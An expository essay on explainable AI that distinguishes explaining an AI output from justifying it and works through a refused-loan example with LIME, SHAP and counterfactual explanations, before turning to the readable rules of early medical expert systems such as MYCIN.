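# Post-hoc, intrinsic and human-centred explanations of AI outputs, and whether they justify them

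## Explaining an output and justifying it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that looks for ways to tell people why an AI system produced a particular result. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, begins with the field's stock example, a refused loan. A bank's scoring system rates an applicant as a poor risk, the bank turns her down, and she asks why. She may want to know what caused the low score, and she may also want to know what justifies refusing her. XAI researchers have mostly worked on the cause of the score, and it is much less clear how far their answers help show whether the refusal was justified.

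The score is the system's output, and the refusal is a decision the bank makes based on it. The applicant is the decision subject. Writers on the topic often don't distinguish outputs from decisions. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, Miller (2018) uses "decision" for any AI output. The difference matters because a bank can make the wrong decision based on a correct score.

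### Why some models are opaque

In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs fit many past examples. Some models remain easy to follow after training. Suppose a bank's formula starts every applicant at 600 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and adds 10 for each year in the same job. An applicant with three missed payments and two years in her job gets 600 − 120 + 20 = 500, and anyone can work out by hand why she got that score.

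A neural network is harder to understand, even when nothing about it is secret. It passes the inputs through many layers, each of which computes weighted sums and transforms the results. A large network has billions of weights, and none of them need correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise. As Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, an engineer could print all the weights and intermediate values. The printout would be a true record of the computation, but nobody could use it for any but the most trivial problem. People call such models opaque, or black boxes. Other models are black boxes because the developer claims the formula as a trade secret, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI*.

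Babic and colleagues favour using the points formula instead of the network where that works. But developers can find it very hard to build a simple model that performs as well as a complex one, and for data such as text and images there may be no such model.

### Three types of explanation

**Post-hoc explanation** uses a separate procedure to explain an output of a trained model without changing the model. The explanation is often a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input contributed to the output, such as missed payments −55, income −20 and years in job +8. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most techniques for explaining large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as post-hoc.

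Sheh and Monteath illustrate a general worry about such accounts with an analogy to curve fitting. Just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, infinitely many explanations fit a single output, but only one of them matches the process that produced it. A procedure with access only to inputs and outputs has to pick from the explanations that fit. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, claiming that post-hoc accounts only approximate a system's outputs and never describe how it reasons. That seems too sweeping to apply to every method. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) identifies an intermediate group of "in-hoc" methods, which use the model's internal values while it runs. Her example is Grad-CAM, which traces signals back through an image-recognition network to highlight the regions of a picture that mattered.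 Sheh and Monteath likewise describe a continuum between accounts from outside and accounts from within.

A model has **intrinsic explainability** if a person can read and follow its working. The points formula has it, and so does a small decision tree, which is a branching series of questions (more than two missed payments? less than a year in the job?) with an output at the end of each branch. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation "introspective" when it comes from the same process that produced the output. They also warn that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is introspective or post-hoc.

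**Human-centred explanation** starts from the recipient. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) identifies "explainable to whom?" as an unspoken question throughout the field, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) calls explainability "an inherently human-centric property". *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* (2025) says an explanation should fit the task its user is doing. Miller, who supplies much of the psychology behind this approach, reports that people rarely want the full set of causes. He finds that they want one or two, and a contrast, such as why the bank refused them *rather than* approving them. He adds that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

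*On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) requires an explanation, by definition, to be intelligible, understandable and acceptable to the person it addresses. It also allows the explanation to be independent of how the system reached its result, especially when the system is a black box. Under this definition, an explanation could fully satisfy its audience and still be wrong about how the system produced the output.

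The labels "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" sort explanations by how someone obtains them. "Human-centred" sorts them by whom they are for. Nothing stops one explanation from carrying a label of each sort, as the refused loan shows:

| | For a specialist | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc** | A list of feature attributions | A short story written from those attributions |
| **Intrinsic** | The whole decision tree | The applicant's own branch, in plain words |

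*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) has a case from the top row, a prediction of high credit risk. It presents the prediction first as raw attributions from SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, then as a verbal description, and then as a narrative that relates the main features to each other. The narrative is human-centred but still post-hoc, because its content comes from SHAP. Better wording cannot correct a mistake in the SHAP attributions. Zhong notes that hybrid methods can carry several valid labels, and proposes recording each step between the evidence and the account that the recipient reads. He insists that researchers have to observe people to find out whether they understand that account.

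### Causes, motives and reasons in favour

Most accounts of explanation in philosophy and psychology tie it to causes, and Miller follows them. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". The roundness of planets has a physical cause but no purpose, whereas designers make ball bearings round so that they roll.

Miller adopts a definition of justification from the computer scientists Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton. A justification explains why a decision is good, and it need not try to describe the process that led to the decision. Builders of medical expert systems, programs that worked from hand-written rules, had encountered the same distinction decades earlier. Usage in XAI is looser. *Human-centered Explainable AI* defines the whole field as techniques that give a "human-understandable justification" for what a system does, and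 Sheh and Monteath call any explanation of a specific decision a "justification". Under either usage, a bare list of causes could count as a justification, which Biran and Cotton's definition rules out because a cause of the refusal may be a bad reason for it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that attention to explanation has led medical AI researchers to neglect justification, and the loose vocabulary has probably contributed.

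Philosophers of action have more precise concepts for distinguishing explanation from justification. Babic and colleagues borrow these concepts and illustrate them by asking why a man called John gives blood. John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. A blood donation van is making its monthly visit to his university, and he knows that the transfusion service will test his blood and notify him if it finds the disease. He could ask his doctor for a test, but he can't be bothered, and the van is easier.

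A causal explanation of John's donation would list the infection scare, the van's timetable, and the state of his nerves and muscles. It can be complete and correct without addressing whether he acted well.

His motivating reason is the consideration he acted on, and knowing it lets us make sense of his behaviour. He wanted to know whether he was infected, and he believed that donating was the easiest way to find out.

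A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or a belief, whether or not anyone acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes such reasons, roughly, as those that a well-informed and impartial observer would judge to favour an action. That observer would notice that a donation from John, who suspects he is infected, puts other people at risk, and that a visit to the doctor would answer his question without that risk.

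Babic and colleagues conclude that John has good motivating reasons but lacks good normative ones. This is perhaps a little strong, because his wish to find out does count for something. They themselves say that "on balance" he has most reason to see his doctor, since the risk to others outweighs the convenience.

The idea that reasons can be outweighed fits the account of normative reasons in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026), in which reasons vary in strength and most facts are not reasons at all. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is a reason to give money to Doctors Without Borders, but the fact that its doctors are 179 cm tall on average is not. The paper also describes someone who donates in order to look good. An act can therefore have a normative reason in its favour that isn't the person's motive, as with this donor, or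 a perfectly clear motive but the balance of reasons against it, as with John.

An AI system's output has causes, but whether the system can have motives is disputed, so a causal explanation of an output need not give anyone's motivating reason. Babic and colleagues think that post-hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't, and they propose to justify what such systems do by normative reasons alone, without explaining the model. A true explanation may also do little to justify an output. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that there is no real justification for such a system's action beyond "it maximized the reward". That explanation may be true, but it counts in favour of the action only to the extent that the reward measures something worth having.

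### What there is to justify

People who ask for an AI system's results to be justified may mean any of three things. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that helps tell these apart, though they use it for a different purpose. The model is a neural network that researchers at Stanford trained on electronic health records to predict which patients would die within the next three to twelve months.

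The output is a claim that this patient will probably die within the year. Supporting that claim requires evidence that it is true, such as the model's record on similar patients or a doctor's independent assessment.

Telling the patient is an act, and whether a doctor should do it depends on what the patient wants to know and how the news would affect the rest of his life. Evidence that the prediction is accurate does not settle the question. Babic and colleagues remark that an explanation of how the model arrived at the prediction would do nothing to relieve the disruption the news would cause.

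Whether the hospital is justified in using the system for every patient on the ward depends on how often the model errs, which patients its errors affect, and how well doctors would manage without it.

A good answer at one level does not guarantee a good answer at another. A bank can have an excellent scoring system that scores one applicant wrongly. It can also score her correctly and still be wrong to refuse her, if the loan was small and a guarantor was available. Still, an answer at one level can support an answer at another. If a system is right 95 times in 100, that is some reason to believe its next output, though a single fact about the case can overturn it.

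### Reasons that do no work, and reasons that fail

Suppose a loan applicant's file shows many missed payments, but the loan officer refuses her because he dislikes her accent. The missed payments favour refusal, but they are not why he refuses. Philosophers call the missing relation between the reason and the refusal *basing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines it for beliefs, saying that a belief is based on a reason if that is a reason for which the person holds it. The idea extends naturally to acts and less naturally to outputs.

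Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, notes that a reason can cause a belief without the belief being based on it, which counts against the simple proposal that a belief is based on whatever reason causes it. Similarly, suppose a fault in a bank's software lowers the score of every applicant whose file runs past two pages. Missed payments make a file longer, so they cause low scores, but in a way that is unrelated to why missed payments are a sign of trouble.

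Bondy lists several alternatives. One depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer, which is hard to apply to a program. On another, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. This is fairly easy to apply to machines. If the score changes when the missed payments are deleted and the system is run again, that is evidence of basing, but not proof, because the two-page fault would pass the test too. A third appeals to what people would say in defence of a belief if asked. A system that generates fluent text might meet that standard even if the reason it gave had played no part in its output.

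A belief can also lose its justification when new facts come in. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), a person stirs a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" into her coffee and finds that it tastes of salt. Until then, she had good grounds for believing that the bowl held sugar. The salty taste is a *defeater* because it removes that justification.

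The philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. If the refused applicant recently paid back a larger loan in full, that is some reason to think she will repay this one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the link between the evidence and the conclusion. If the bank's records turn out to belong to another woman of the same name, the applicant's score is no evidence either way about whether she will repay. Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, makes this point with a table that looks red under red light, which may well be red, though you can't find out by looking at it.

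A causal explanation can matter to justification even when it gives no reason in favour of an output, because it can reveal a defeater, a reason that undermines the output's justification. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent procedure for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned how the procedure worked would trust it less. The explanation does not justify any allocation, but it exposes a flaw that undermines some of them. It can do this only if it describes the procedure accurately.

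### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what produced the output, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces its reader. If a bank's model scored an applicant on her postcode alone, "your postcode lowered your score" is faithful, but "your income was too low" may be more plausible.

Some researchers defend explanations that are plausible but not faithful, at least for some purposes. Miller grants that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may work better than a more likely one that doesn't convince, though he notes that the explainer and the recipient then want different things. Sheh and Monteath would let a service robot give whichever sufficiently plausible account of its behaviour its user will most readily accept, but they require the true reason for accident investigations and legal compliance.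 A plausible account seems acceptable for a robot that took the long way round a building, but a refused applicant who means to challenge the bank needs the true reason, as an investigator does.

Some of Swamy's results suggest that recipients cannot even tell which explanations are faithful. She applied five post-hoc methods to models that predict whether students will pass online courses, and compared the features that each method ranked as important for the same students and the same models. The methods disagreed systematically. They may not all have been measuring quite the same thing, but if each list is meant as *the* account of what drove a prediction, they cannot all be right. In a further study, 26 university educators looked at explanations for pairs of courses. More than three quarters of them found something they could act on when designing their next course, but they disagreed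 about which explanations deserved trust, so their expertise did not settle which to believe. The study covers a small group in one field, and a teacher's sense of what matters in a course is a judgement about students, not about the inside of a model.

Faithfulness is also separate from justification. "Your postcode lowered your score" could be entirely faithful to the model without being a good reason to refuse anyone. "You missed three payments" could be a good reason, but it would be unfaithful if the model never used the payment record.

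### Three questions for any explanation

Someone who receives an explanation of an AI system's output, and wants to know whether it also justifies the output or the decision that followed, can ask:

1. **Does the explanation report what produced the output?** This is the question of faithfulness, and a convincing account may fail it.
2. **Does it contain something that counts in favour of the output or the decision?** For an output, that means a reason to think it correct. For a decision, it means a reason to think it right, and one that survives any defeaters.
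3. **Did the output depend on that consideration, and is there someone who must answer for it?** A good reason that played no part is like the missed payments in the prejudiced officer's file. And since a scoring formula cannot take the blame for a bad refusal, there has to be a person or an institution that stands behind the reason and can defend it, or withdraw the decision when the defence fails.

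## A refused loan explained after the fact with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

A man applies for a loan. The bank's model, a neural network that nobody can interpret, estimates his risk of default at 0.70, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.50. When he asks why he was refused, the bank could answer with any of three popular post-hoc methods. LIME and SHAP attribute the model's output to features of his application, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have got him the loan. All three test the model by running it again on altered versions of his application.

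To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only his income and his existing debt. The numbers in his case are invented.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input, much as a winding road looks straight for a few metres. LIME fits a simple model to that short stretch, in four steps:

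1. Make altered copies of the input by switching some of its features off. In a text this means deleting words, and in a photograph it means greying out patches. In a loan application it has to mean something like putting in another person's figure, so suppose the bank uses those of A, an applicant it approved.
2. Run the model on every copy. With A's income and A's debt, the model gives 0.20. With the refused man's income and A's debt it gives 0.30, with A's income and his debt 0.40, and with both of his own figures 0.70.
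3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. When there are many features, LIME also limits how many of them the linear model may use. The coefficients are the attributions.

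Say that his own application gets a weight of 1, a copy with one altered feature 0.5, and the copy with both altered 0.2. The best fit is then

risk ≈ 0.10 + 0.24 × (his income) + 0.34 × (his debt)

where each bracket is 1 if the copy has his own figure and 0 if it has A's. LIME would report his debt as the main reason for the score, followed by his income.

The fitted model gives him a risk of 0.68, while the real one gave him 0.70. The two differ because his income and debt together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, which a linear model with one term per feature cannot represent. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The attributions also depend on the weighting, and fall to 0.20 and 0.30 if all four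 copies get the same weight.

With two features there are four copies to run, but with twenty there are more than a million, so LIME has to work from a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method fairly robust to noise in the sample, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation adds its own sources of uncertainty.

To test whether LIME is faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to simple models that classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each output depended on. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is a good result, but the test was designed to cover only models that people could already understand without LIME.

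### SHAP and the choice of a reference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one contribution per feature. To decide what the contributions should be, they turned to game theory and the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a team earns among its members. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the team and the output as the earnings. The attribution to feature i is

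φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's own values and the rest have reference values. The last bracket is therefore the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction weights these changes so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

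Two features can come in only two orders, so each difference gets a weight of one half. Against A, the sums are:

- Income: ½ × (0.30 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.20
- Debt: ½ × (0.40 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.30

The attributions add up to 0.50, the gap between A's 0.20 and the refused man's 0.70. His income alone adds 0.10, his debt alone adds 0.20, and their combination adds a further 0.20, which the formula divides equally between the two features. Nothing inside the network determines that each feature should be credited with half of the joint effect.

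Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only rule of this form with three properties. The contributions must add up to the output. A missing feature must get nothing. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. These seem like reasonable demands, but the proof holds only for a given way of filling in the missing features, and somebody has to choose that way. Suppose the bank compares the man with B, another approved applicant, instead of A:

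| Figures given to the model | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's income, reference's debt | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| His income, reference's debt | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Reference's income, his debt | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| His income, his debt | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Attribution to income | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| Attribution to debt | 0.30 | 0.275 |

The main reason for his score changes from his debt to his income when he is compared with B instead of A, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

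SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it starts from the model's average output over many people, so it does not depend on a single reference. But someone still has to choose the people, and that choice can change the explanation. If the group consists of applicants like A and applicants like B, debt ranks above income when more than a third of them are like A, and below it when fewer are.

Both attributions describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions: why his risk is higher than A's, and why it is higher than B's. Miller's finding that people want contrasts suggests that this is the right sort of answer to give. But if the bank leaves out the comparison and writes to him that the main reason was his debt, he cannot know that a different choice of reference would have produced a different letter.

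### What would have got him the loan

A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if some of the inputs were different, rather than dividing up the score. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of an applicant who would have got a loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Software usually finds such an explanation by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output. Huang and Grote credit a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues with making counterfactual explanations the standard way to help people understand and respond to automated decisions.

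The table already contains the refused man's counterfactuals. The model gives 0.40 with A's income and his own debt, and 0.30 with his own income and A's debt. He gets the loan in both cases, so changing either feature alone would have been enough. The same is true with B's values, where the figures are 0.30 and 0.35. Changing the reference from A to B reversed the attributions, but it doesn't change this result.

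The counterfactuals also show that the attributions are a poor guide to the bank's decision. LIME and SHAP divide up the score, but the decision depends only on whether the score is above 0.50. With A as the reference, the refusal needed both his income and his debt, so neither is more the reason for it than the other, however the attributions rank them. The attributions also don't predict the effect of a change. Someone who subtracts income's 0.20 from 0.70 will expect a score of 0.50, exactly the bank's limit, but the model gives 0.40.

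### Explainers that disagree, and explainers that someone has fooled

To find out how often this sort of conflict arises in practice, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees said explanations disagreed when they had different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it. This interviewee would trust the model's output given the first explanation but not the second.

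Krishna and colleagues then ran six explainers, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. The datasets included German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by twenty features each, and COMPAS, which describes several thousand criminal defendants by seven features each. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features to rank. But when the features were large patches of photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

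Some of this disagreement arises because explainers measure different things. One may measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, while another compares the input with a distant reference, and both can be right. But a practitioner still has to decide what to tell people. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Nearly another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations and is likely to discard those that show a model doing something strange.

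The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no method at all. That figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work.

Agreement between two explainers does not prove that they are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gave developers a way to control, during training, how much explainers disagree about a model. This may be useful in practice, but if a developer trained the model to make two explainers agree, their agreement does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

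A bank could also use these explanations to deceive applicants deliberately. Krishna and colleagues cite 2020 work by Dylan Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP are open to deliberate attack and to "fairwashing", which means covering an unfair model with a fair-looking explanation. Both methods base their explanations on the model's outputs for altered inputs, and a dishonest developer can try to make those outputs look innocent. An applicant whom the model marked down for his race might then be given an explanation that lists his income as the main factor.

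Researchers have drawn different lessons from these problems. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* criticises applied work in areas such as healthcare and education for tending to rely on a single explainer, and calls for neural networks that are interpretable by design. Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

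### Limits that better software cannot remove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that improving on the explainers of 2022 would solve the problem.

Two models that use only income could both give the refused man a risk of 0.70 and A a risk of 0.40, so SHAP would attribute 0.30 to income in each. The models could still differ at incomes in between. Earning slightly more might lower his risk in one model but raise it in the other, where risk starts to fall only at a much higher income. He cannot tell from the 0.30 which model he faces, even though they call for opposite advice.

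The theorem generalises this to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another popular method for neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both, because one can change the model far from the input to get the desired attribution without changing its behaviour nearby.

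Now suppose someone uses the attribution to test whether a model behaves in one way or another near the input. The test's sensitivity is how reliably it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is how reliably it rules out a behaviour that is absent. The theorem implies that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with one half on each side. So in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

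The theorem does not apply to very simple models. In a linear model, for example, attributions do reveal what each feature does. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks. Worst cases may also be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, training ten networks on each and testing them on twenty examples. They checked whether an attribution could reveal if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and some simpler methods could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

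The 0.30 in the example is still a correct account of the difference between the man and A, but it is a mistake to read it as a forecast of what would happen if he earned more. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The counterfactuals for the refused loan did this on a small scale.

In the example, the model stays fixed, but a bank may also retrain its model. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, which they define as ranking every feature without ties. If two features carry much the same information, equally good models may rely on either one, so a ranking that describes each model faithfully has to change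 from one model to the next.

The result is close to obvious when put like that, but it matters how often the situation arises. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They illustrate the problem with a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Over twenty retrainings on the same data, they say, SHAP can rank each feature first about half the time, and the notice that American credit law requires for a refused applicant would vary accordingly. They propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the features cannot be separated.

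I would expect many applicants to find a tie unsatisfying, but it may be the honest answer.

If an equally accurate model trained on the same records could have led the bank to blame the man's income instead, then the ranking in his letter depends more on which model the bank happened to train than on anything about him.

### Getting the next loan and challenging the last refusal

Suppose the bank tells the man that he would have got the loan with A's level of debt. Huang and Grote distinguish between recourse, where he pays off some debt and applies again, and contesting the decision, where he uses the information to demand that the bank revoke its refusal. If he seeks recourse, he takes for granted that the refusal was correct, whereas he would contest it because he suspects an error, and the bank may not want to help him find it.

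Advice about recourse can be impossible to follow, as when an applicant would have succeeded if he were three years younger. It may also ignore how changing one feature affects others, such as the effect of income on savings. But even perfect advice would not justify the refusal. If the bank's records still include a debt that the man has repaid, "reduce your debt" is accurate about the model but useless to him.

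Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would expose the error if it stated the required ratio, since she could work out that hers is already low enough, but not if it were about some other feature. They point out that the bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

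The counterfactuals that help people contest decisions tend to differ from those that help with recourse. Huang and Grote imagine that a firm would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change, and he can act on it, but the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for a complaint. An employer who tells him only about the extra year conceals those grounds, even though the explanation is true. Checking each suspect feature separately is not enough, because a firm might reject someone it would have hired only as a white man, and not as a white woman or a man of another race. With ten suspect features, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

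They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from case workers who know the law and the statistics. The number is limited because unrestricted queries could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit the proposal would be expensive, and they don't claim it would always uncover an error.

Huang and Grote use "justification" for a separate question, whether an institution should use the model at all, which experts answer mainly from its track record and its fairness across the whole population. They acknowledge that others think justifying an automated decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. The man who was refused the loan has an interest in both whether the lender should use the model and why it refused him.

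### Exposing a bad reason and supplying a good one

Another of Huang and Grote's invented cases shows how an explanation can help someone dispute a single output. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation says it would not have done so if he were not vegan. This generally makes sense, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The model may be right about 95% of patients, but he now has a good argument that he belongs to the other 5%. Pollock would call this an undercutting defeater, and Yaojun could not have found it from the prediction alone.

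Explanations can also reveal reasons to distrust a whole model. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied classifiers built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, showed that the classifiers relied on marks unrelated to the disease. Such a classifier can do well on test images that carry the same marks, but that doesn't justify trusting it at a hospital whose images lack them.

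Ribeiro and colleagues report a similar failure. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right about 94.0% of held-out test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On web pages from elsewhere, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

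They also tested whether people notice such problems. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and showed its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing which parts of the images LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although asking the same students twice may have made some of them suspicious.

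An auditor can follow up a hint from an imperfect explainer by testing the model directly. Much of the criticism of post-hoc methods does not undermine this benefit. Some philosophers think explanations are best understood as a sanity check of this kind, and that cleaning the data or detecting unfamiliar inputs is often more efficient.

However, an explanation can expose a bad reason for an output without supplying a good one. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words and retrained the religion classifier, its accuracy on the outside web pages rose to 69.0%, which still left it wrong about nearly a third of them. The improvement justifies preferring the new classifier to the old one, but the evidence for it is the accuracy figure, not the highlighted words. A single bad reason can be enough to undermine an output, but finding none is not enough to justify it, because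 the explainer may have missed bad reasons or someone may have hidden them.

A reasonable-looking explanation can even accompany a wrong output. Ribeiro and colleagues examined an image classifier that labelled an acoustic guitar as electric. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which they say enhances trust in the classifier because it shows that the mistake was not unreasonable. That may be a fair view of the classifier, but the explanation does not make the label correct.

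Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, imagine a user whose email filter has classified a message as spam. She might ask why the filter classified it that way, or she might ask about email itself and what distinguishes spam from normal messages. They argue that XAI algorithms can only answer questions that amount to representing the model as a simple function of attributes people understand. They also criticise the common assumption that people will accept an explanation of a model as a justification of the decisions based on it, and will therefore trust it.

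In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that "explanation" in XAI generally concerns how a model works, not how the world works. They propose that experts verify outputs instead. They also argue that a simple stand-in for an opaque model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, since a perfect stand-in would mean the model was never opaque. This argument seems to overlook that an explanation of one output does not have to reproduce the whole model. The refused man's counterfactuals, for example, are exactly right about the cases they describe.

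"Your debt added 0.30 to your score" is a statement about the model. The case for refusing the applicant depends on a different claim, that people with debts like his often fail to repay, and the bank needs repayment records to support it.

If the bank has those records, the attribution is again useful as evidence that the score was based on something that bears on repayment, unlike the missed payments in the prejudiced loan officer's file. But it cannot show that 0.30 was the right amount to add or that 0.50 is the right cutoff.

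## Medical expert systems whose rules could be read: MYCIN and XPLAIN

The bank needed LIME or SHAP because nobody could read its model. An obvious way to avoid that problem is to use a program that people can read, and AI researchers built many such programs in the 1970s and 1980s. These expert systems used rules that people wrote after questioning specialists. Some of the researchers then found that such a program could show all of its reasoning without giving a doctor any reason to think the reasoning was sound.

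MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, doctors had been prescribing broad-spectrum antibiotics without first making a diagnosis, which raised fears of resistant bacteria. When MYCIN's developers surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation program, according to *Explanation as a Topic*. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of 15 desirable abilities in which never making a wrong diagnosis came 14th.

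### WHY and HOW

Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a typical MYCIN rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was still undetermined, determining it became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by trying more rules or asking the doctor. It kept a record of every goal, every rule it tried, and why any rule failed.

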